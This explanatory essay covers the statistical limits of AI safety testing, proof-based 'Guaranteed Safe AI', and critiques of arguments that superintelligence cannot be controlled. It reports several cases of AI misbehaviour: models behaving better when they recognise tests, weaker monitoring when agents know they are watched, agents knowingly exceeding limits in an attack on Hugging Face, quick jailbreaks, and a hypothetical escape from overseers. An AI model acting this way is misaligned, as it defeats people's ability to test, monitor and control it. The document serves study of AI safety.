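Suppose an assistant passes 3,000 independent tests that represent its later use. If it fails each test with probability p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.001 and lower when p is higher. Statisticians can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, a classical result that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to work from 1934 and 1983.

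| Failure rate below | Clean tests needed | Failures still possible in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

Tests without failures give only an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so establishing the bound with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Navaie (2026) uses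 as an analogy, not a target for AI, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Demonstrating that rate with the same confidence from failure-free tests alone would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

A clean result also does little to distinguish between two very low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the hypothesis that a system fails at some rate with one that it fails half as often. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, a clean run of 520 tests multiplies the odds of the safer hypothesis by about 14. If they are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, it multiplies them by only 1.03. By contrast, a single reproducible harmful answer is enough to show that the system can give one.

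Tests can provide more information than a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to give a forbidden answer to each test question, even if it doesn't do so during the test, and extrapolates to the much larger number of questions in deployment. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a forbidden answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, which the forecast depends on, the riskiest of ten million has a one-in-ten chance.

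A developer who fixes failures as they appear may also want to know how much risk remains from kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on this risk that is valid no matter when the tester stops. Its experiment compared the limit with the true remaining risk by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961. Developers can't make this comparison because they don't have a complete collection of future uses.

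### Rare failures at scale

As the first section noted, even rare failures add up over many uses. The number of failures a developer should expect depends on what counts as one, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). This might include only harmful answers, or also answers that should have been refusals, or gibberish as well.

Repeated use is one of Großmann's three reasons for thinking that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. The second is that a failure can multiply if a system copies itself. If each affected system affects two more, a single failure reaches about 1,000 systems in nine rounds, and the failure rate per use is a poor guide to the total harm. The third is that systems change, and competition may favour versions that perform or persist better at the expense of alignment.

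The table above supports the first of these reasons. To be confident of less than one expected failure, a developer needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses. No company can test a popular assistant that much before releasing it, but it can release the assistant in stages. After 3,000 clean tests, it might allow 10,000 uses, in which it should expect at most about ten failures. If reviewers check all of them and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 0.02 per cent, and the company can allow more uses. Staged release works for failures that people notice quickly and can fix. It doesn't help with a failure that spreads before anyone notices, which is where Großmann's argument is most convincing.

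### Whether the tests are independent

The limit of 3/n assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each in 30 wordings, and the assistant gets either every wording of a question right or every wording wrong. The company then has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. In ten million uses, that allows almost 300,000 failures instead of 10,000.

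*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives examples of counts from AI developers that can't be treated as numbers of independent trials. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reported rate of 0 per cent doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and the rounding rule. With 3,000 trials, 14 failures would round to 0 per cent.

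Independence also matters when a system has layers of protection. Suppose a model and a separate filter each pass 3,000 clean tests, and harm occurs only if both fail. If their failures are independent, the combined rate is below about one in a million. But the same unusual question might defeat both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound from 2020 that does not assume independence. It allows a combined rate of up to about one in 2,000, the same limit that 6,000 clean tests of the whole system would give.

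### Whether the tests are representative

Even a large number of independent tests can miss failures that users will encounter. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a system that fails in response to a trigger that is rare in tests but common in deployment. If the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in 20 per cent of real uses, the paper's bound implies that any method of estimating the failure rate in deployment from 3,000 tests has an average error of at least 3.7 percentage points in the worst case.

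Deployment can also differ from testing because people react to the system. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. People who try to break a system don't choose questions at random, so they can cause failures far more often than the rate for typical users would suggest.

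Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can raise a safety score without making a model safer. Großmann also cites a 2026 finding by Kale and colleagues that monitoring becomes less reliable when AI agents know they are being observed. These findings show that the problem occurs, but not how often a deployed model recognises a test or how much its behaviour then changes. A developer would need those figures to correct the 0.1 per cent limit for this effect.

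### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and propose an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Such a proof can cover untested inputs and doesn't depend on whether the system recognises when it is being tested.

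They give examples of what the two descriptions might contain.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program from C to Rust | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks listed security flaws | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Driving a car | A ranked set of traffic and safety rules, with a smaller set for unfamiliar situations | Other road users, the vehicle, the road and the weather |
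| Diagnosing disease | Accurate diagnoses and effective treatment | Human physiology and outside causes of disease |

The translation task needs a small world model and a fairly exact specification, while the medical one would require a formal account of the human body. For systems that deal with people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. The verifier would have to prove safety for every behaviour in the set. This is more reliable than a single prediction but may rule out useful actions, because a large enough set will include very bad behaviour.

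The guarantee weakens as the world model's errors build up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37 per cent probability of safety. Raising this to 99 per cent requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Establishing that rate by testing the world model would take about 300,000 independent and representative steps without an error, so the limits of finite testing apply to the world model too. Developers can reduce this problem by basing parts of the model on well-established physics or on the exact rules of a programming language.

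The specification is difficult to write because a formal definition of harm is itself a proxy, as earlier sections explained. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimisation gains nothing. They also point to useful tasks with simple specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens.

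Großmann objects that these guarantees are conditional on the specification and the world model, and that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open, changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A self-driving car, for example, could monitor those assumptions as it drives and fall back on simpler behaviour when one fails. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker, because a system can predict well enough to reach its own goal without predicting every side effect, and people may not be able to read its predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability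 in models of human behaviour.

### From the proposal to working tools

Researchers have made more progress on parts of this approach than on the whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models and measured the error that the simplification introduced. But Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate prediction isn't enough, because errors in a system's observations, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

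The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Technical Area 2 of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for the whole approach, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists it as cancelled. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it would instead expand its work on tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to support mathematical assurance in more areas, including software and hardware verification.

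By May 2026, the programme had narrowed its applications to cybersecurity, which ARIA attributes to the rapid advance of AI capabilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified software and other products. The thesis cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The conditions of Guaranteed Safe AI are also easiest to meet in software, because the rules of a programming language supply much of the world model.

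## Arguments that no superintelligence can be controlled

Dalrymple and colleagues treat the limits of testing as a reason to look for stronger guarantees. Other writers conclude from these limits and related theorems that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger wants to stop.

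| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger would benefit from exercise |

Yampolskiy claims to prove that none of the four types of control can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. To argue against explicit control, he imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order.

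The reasoning is valid, but it applies to anything that takes orders. A soldier or a three-line program can't carry out this order either. The argument proves only that no agent can obey every order that can be put into words. A car that accepts only "stop", "go" and "pull over" can obey every order it accepts. A car that understands ordinary speech can't, but it can reply that the order makes no sense, and the passenger has just as much control over it.

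The argument against delegated control is not a proof. Yampolskiy objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He argues that these improved people would have different values from ours, so the AI would be serving somebody else. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since it would otherwise be of little use. But a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants is still useful, because she knows more medicine. Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he describes as trade-offs between the two extremes.

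He also argues that people can give dangerous orders, so an AI that obeys everyone is unsafe, while an AI that refuses some orders is not under control. This conflict depends on defining control as obedience to every user. A bank has more control over its money when its computer stops cashiers from approving very large payments.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that superintelligence can't be controlled depends on requiring complete certainty. He accepts that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system might be very useful and pose only a limited risk. The 2020 version of the paper lists no journal or conference, and it doesn't define safety or control precisely enough for anyone to check the proof formally.

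### Results from other fields

Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. He reasons that if controlling AI requires solving an unsolvable problem, then controlling AI is impossible. The logic is sound, but applying it requires showing that control depends on solving the exact problem that the theorem proves unsolvable.

One of his examples comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control systems. Ashby considered a regulator that detects disturbances only through the errors they cause. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because if it removed every error, it would have no information about the disturbances it must correct for. An ordinary thermostat works this way, since it starts heating only once the room has cooled a little. It still keeps the room comfortable, and an outdoor sensor would let it react before the room cools.

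Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit beyond what it could achieve without that information. This limits how precisely anyone can steer a complicated system, but some forms of control need very little precision.

Yampolskiy gives most weight to a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Since people can't model a superintelligence, he concludes that they can't control one. But the theorem describes only optimal regulators, and an adequate one can work with much less information about the system. For example, a person can unplug a chess computer without predicting its next move. A superintelligence might anticipate and prevent an attempt to unplug it, but whether it would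 depends on its abilities and aims, which the theorem doesn't address.

Ashby did not find such limits discouraging. He compared his law about the range of responses a regulator needs to the conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion but was of great value to engineers. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023, is more cautious than Yampolskiy's verdict because it ties each result to the exact claim it concerns.

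### Safe policies as a set of measure zero

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five mathematical arguments against alignment. In the geometric one, Yao claims that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero among all possible settings. Measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line has no area, so a dart that lands at a random point on a board has zero probability of hitting a given line.

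Training moves a network's parameters towards a target, so a target of measure zero is not the obstacle it would be if developers chose parameters at random. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and its error is x² + y². The error is zero only at x = y = 0, a single point, which has measure zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a step size of a quarter, each step halves the distance to that point, so 20 steps reduce the distance to about a millionth of its original value from any starting point.

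In a second theorem about training, Yao proves that a training path almost never meets the safe set. One of the theorem's three axioms is that almost every path that starts outside the set stays outside, so the rest of the proof only has to show that training almost never starts inside it.

The proof that safe settings have measure zero is also wrong. Yao calls a network safe if its margin, the distance between its inputs and the boundary where its behaviour changes, is at least some amount ε. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network gives a dangerous answer only above a threshold w. With ε = 0.1, every threshold of 1.1 or more is safe, so the safe settings fill a whole range and do not have measure zero. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε, but this is false for any network whose margin is larger than ε. A threshold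 of 1.5, for example, stays safe if it changes by up to 0.4.

Yao's own simulation also shows that safe policies do not have measure zero. If they did, the expected number in a random sample would be zero, but 186 of the 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1 per cent.

Yao makes a related argument by counting possible behaviours. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 65,536 functions that give a yes-or-no output, and Yao assumes that only one of them is safe. Likewise, only one of these functions correctly computes the last digit of the sum of two 2-bit numbers, but engineers can still build adding circuits because they don't pick functions at random.

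### Allowing a small error

*The Alignment Trap* also claims that these results survive if a small amount of error is acceptable, but Yao's proof treats a larger set of policies as part of a smaller one. Every policy with an error of at most 0.001 also has an error of at most 0.01, so raising the limit can only add policies. For example, if a parameter can take any value from −1 to 1 and the error is its distance from 0, only one value has no error, but 1 per cent of the range has an error of at most 0.01.

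Another of Yao's theorems, about checking a policy, is sound. Any logical formula with m yes-or-no inputs can be turned into a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is always safe only if the formula is true for every input. A fast way to verify all such policies would therefore be a fast way to recognise formulas that are always true, and most computer scientists believe no fast general method for that exists.

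A formula that is sometimes false makes the policy fail on at least one of the 2^m inputs, so the theorem still holds if the permitted failure rate is below 1/2^m. This threshold is about one in a million when m is 20, and about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰ when m is 300. Yao argues that dangerous systems need a failure rate of at most one in a billion, and that this rate is below the threshold once a system is complex enough. But it is below the threshold only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can then test every input, since there are at most 537 million. For larger m, about three billion random tests without a failure would support a limit of one in a billion on the failure rate, assuming that all inputs are equally likely in use.

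Yao's central argument, which is not mathematical, is that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for a task, but teaching a system a safety rule takes examples that cover the whole rule, which would require knowing it completely. Yao assumes that the examples must cover the whole rule. Machine learning is useful because systems generalise from incomplete examples, and without that ability they couldn't learn to recognise a cat. They may generalise safety rules badly, but finding that out requires experiments.

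Yao wrote the proofs with help from language models and said in June 2025 that a formal check of the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean was still in progress.

### How Yao defines safety

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao extends the conclusion to almost all neural networks. A family of networks is a universal approximator if large enough members can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Yao claims that every useful universal approximator has catastrophic failures throughout its range of inputs.

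The paper never formally defines "safe". It in effect treats a catastrophe as a place where a small change in the input causes a large change in behaviour. For networks made of ReLU units, Yao counts every boundary where a unit switches on or off as a catastrophe. But a ReLU's output doesn't jump there. Moving the input from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by only 0.01.

This definition does not refer to harm. Under it, a medical system that recommended the same lethal dose to every patient would have no catastrophes, because its answer never changes. A car that brakes sharply once an obstacle comes within a certain distance would have a catastrophe, even though a safe car should brake this way.

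Yao calculates that the complexity of a network that takes two numbers as input can be at most about 0.00003 if only 1 per cent of inputs may be unstable. Yao measures complexity by the number of units or parameters, so a network with a single parameter exceeds this limit by a factor of about 35,000. The formula also wrongly implies that more inputs are near a boundary when "near" means a smaller distance. Another bound in the same paper has the correct relation.

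The general argument relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney, for which the paper gives no reference. Yao takes it to show that almost every smooth function has singularities everywhere. Whitney's 1955 theorem is about smooth maps from one plane to another, and it implies that their singular points typically lie along curves, so most points are not singular. Even if a family of networks could represent badly behaved functions, training would not necessarily produce them.

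Yao's best evidence is the empirical finding that researchers can often change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice. This matters to anyone who uses a network where attackers can choose the inputs, but it doesn't prove that no useful network could resist such attacks.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a much more careful theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They show that no system that either solves a problem or abstains can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and a group of people trusts it if they assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving any problem that a person can provably solve.

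In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always answers "yes", answers "no" or abstains when someone asks whether a program eventually stops. Consider a program G that asks A about G itself, then runs forever if A answers "yes" and stops otherwise. An accurate A can't answer "yes", because G would then run forever. G therefore stops, so "no" would also be wrong and A has to abstain. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

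The gap arises because G depends on A's answer, not because people reason better than A. Suppose a program asks Ann, who never makes mistakes, whether it will stop, and then does the opposite of what she predicts. Ann can't give a correct answer, but Ben, who trusts her, can prove that the program stops if she abstains. Another AI system that assumed A was accurate could also prove that G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people can always outdo machines, and they distinguish their result from older arguments of that kind by John Lucas and Roger Penrose.

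A similar result holds for harm. If A always answers and never causes harm itself, there is a harmless program that people who trust A can prove harmless but A can't. The limits also apply to systems that give probabilities. If a system always either abstains or gives a probability within 25 percentage points of the true one, it abstains on some program that provably stops at least 99 per cent of the time.

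The main proof is short and complete. Panigrahy and Sharan thank anonymous reviewers but name no journal or conference. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of problems. A company could accept the theorem and lose little, because its coding assistant would only need to answer "don't know" about some programs that depend on the assistant's own verdicts. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such programs may become less contrived as more software calls general-purpose AI systems.

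### Competing agents as the answer

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) argues from logic that full alignment is mathematically impossible for any AI with general intelligence. The paper opens by arguing that such a system must be able to perform any computation, so by Gödel's theorem it will meet true statements that it can't prove. The system will then have to rely on guesses or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable behaviour. Any set of constraints around it would be incomplete too.

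Gödel's theorem supports the claim about unprovable statements, but the claim that they lead to misalignment is an assumption. An unprovable statement may be about whole numbers and have no effect on how the system treats people. A system that is unsure whether an arithmetical conjecture is true can still follow a rule never to send money without permission.

A 2025 journal paper attributes divergence from human norms to a system's ability to explore and develop goals, according to *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary by Springer Nature Research Communities. The summary describes this divergence as a logical consequence of general intelligence. But the ability to develop new goals doesn't determine which goals a system will develop, and that may depend on how people build and train it.

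Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose encouraging a variety of AI agents with different goals, so that no single agent dominates and friendlier ones can neutralise hostile ones. They argue that if the agents are independent, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. If each of ten independent agents had a 10 per cent chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten did would be one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one did would be 65 per cent. Having more agents therefore helps only if the others can stop the harmful ones. Independence is also doubtful for agents trained on similar data with similar methods. Yampolskiy argues the opposite, that several AIs are harder to make safe than one.

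The group tested its idea with debates between chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources. A human tried to provoke the commercial models, and two open models played the same role among the open ones. In the commercial group, only the human made a large share of risky comments. The open models expressed more varied opinions. These experiments show how far chatbots shift their stated opinions in a debate, but not whether one AI agent could stop another from doing damage.

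### Alignment as an unfinished task

Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, can't be solved in general, and wouldn't be enough to make society safe. He relies on other people's theorems and on a wider argument about society.

The first claim is partly about timing. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have seemed aligned by the standards of the time. If Transformers later caused serious harm, someone who judged the system by its consequences would have to call it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann therefore thinks the alignment target should be fixed in advance. But people disagree about what it should be, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use.

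For the second claim, Großmann cites the undecidability of harm, the difficulty of verifying neural networks, and the ways training can exploit a proxy. From *The Alignment Trap* he takes only its theorem on the difficulty of verification, which is sound. He also cites Mattsson and colleagues, who prove in a game-theoretic model that if an AI can't tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest ones also helps the malicious ones. An assistant could avoid this by checking who is asking, which would give it information it lacks in the model.

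Großmann grants that the verification results describe worst cases and that developers can solve narrow problems, but he asks for a general guarantee. If "solved" means having that guarantee, his second claim is well supported. Even so, developers might be able to reduce the risk to an acceptable level without one. Großmann replies that rare failures add up, but whether they add up to an unacceptable risk depends on how rare and how serious they are.

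The third claim needs no impossibility theorem. Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, and the software responds to the new records by sending still more patrols there. This can happen even if the officers record crime accurately. Großmann also cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that no such study establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The evidence shows that good behaviour by individual systems may not be enough, but not that groups of them will usually behave badly.

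Großmann advises monitoring the effects of AI continuously, holding the people who deploy it responsible, and helping institutions adapt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, wants development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures that society already needs. His paper lists no journal or conference.

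### Controlling something more capable than its overseers

People can believe that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable without relying on a theorem. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, write that people may find it nearly impossible to control a far more intelligent system that is trying to escape. Such a system could find weaknesses its overseers had missed, predict their responses and persuade some of them to help it.

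Chess shows how controlling a superintelligence could be impossible in practice without being mathematically impossible. The game is finite, so a perfect strategy exists, and no theorem rules out a beginner playing it. A beginner will still lose every game to a strong chess program. A problem can also be unsolvable in general but manageable in practice. No method can correctly predict whether each possible program is harmful, yet people safely use many programs every day.

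The informal argument depends on how large the gap in ability is, whether the system is working against its overseers, and what advantages the overseers have. A chess beginner would have a much better chance against a program if they could take back moves, or if the program had only a king and pawns. Everitt and Hutter see people's ability to design the system and choose its goals as an important advantage. A more intelligent system isn't a threat if its only goal is to help. The theorems on values and proxies address whether developers can reliably give it that goal, and they don't rule out partial success.

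The expert opinions Yampolskiy collected vary widely. Baumann put the chance of successful alignment at about 80 per cent, after allowing for the views of others, while another writer gave humanity about a 1 per cent chance of aligning a fully automated AI within 20 years. Yampolskiy notes that neither side offers rigorous proof.

Evidence from actual systems can make these estimates less speculative. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond what their developers intended but continued. One said it did so because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. This shows that AI systems can knowingly exceed their limits, though it can't establish what a much more capable system would do.

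Such evidence may be of limited use if, as Yampolskiy argues, developers will have several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at controlling a superintelligence. A method that worked on every earlier system could fail the first time a system was able to defeat it. Developers could look for this weakness in advance by asking strong systems to break safeguards run by weaker ones and measuring how quickly the safeguards fail as the gap in ability grows.
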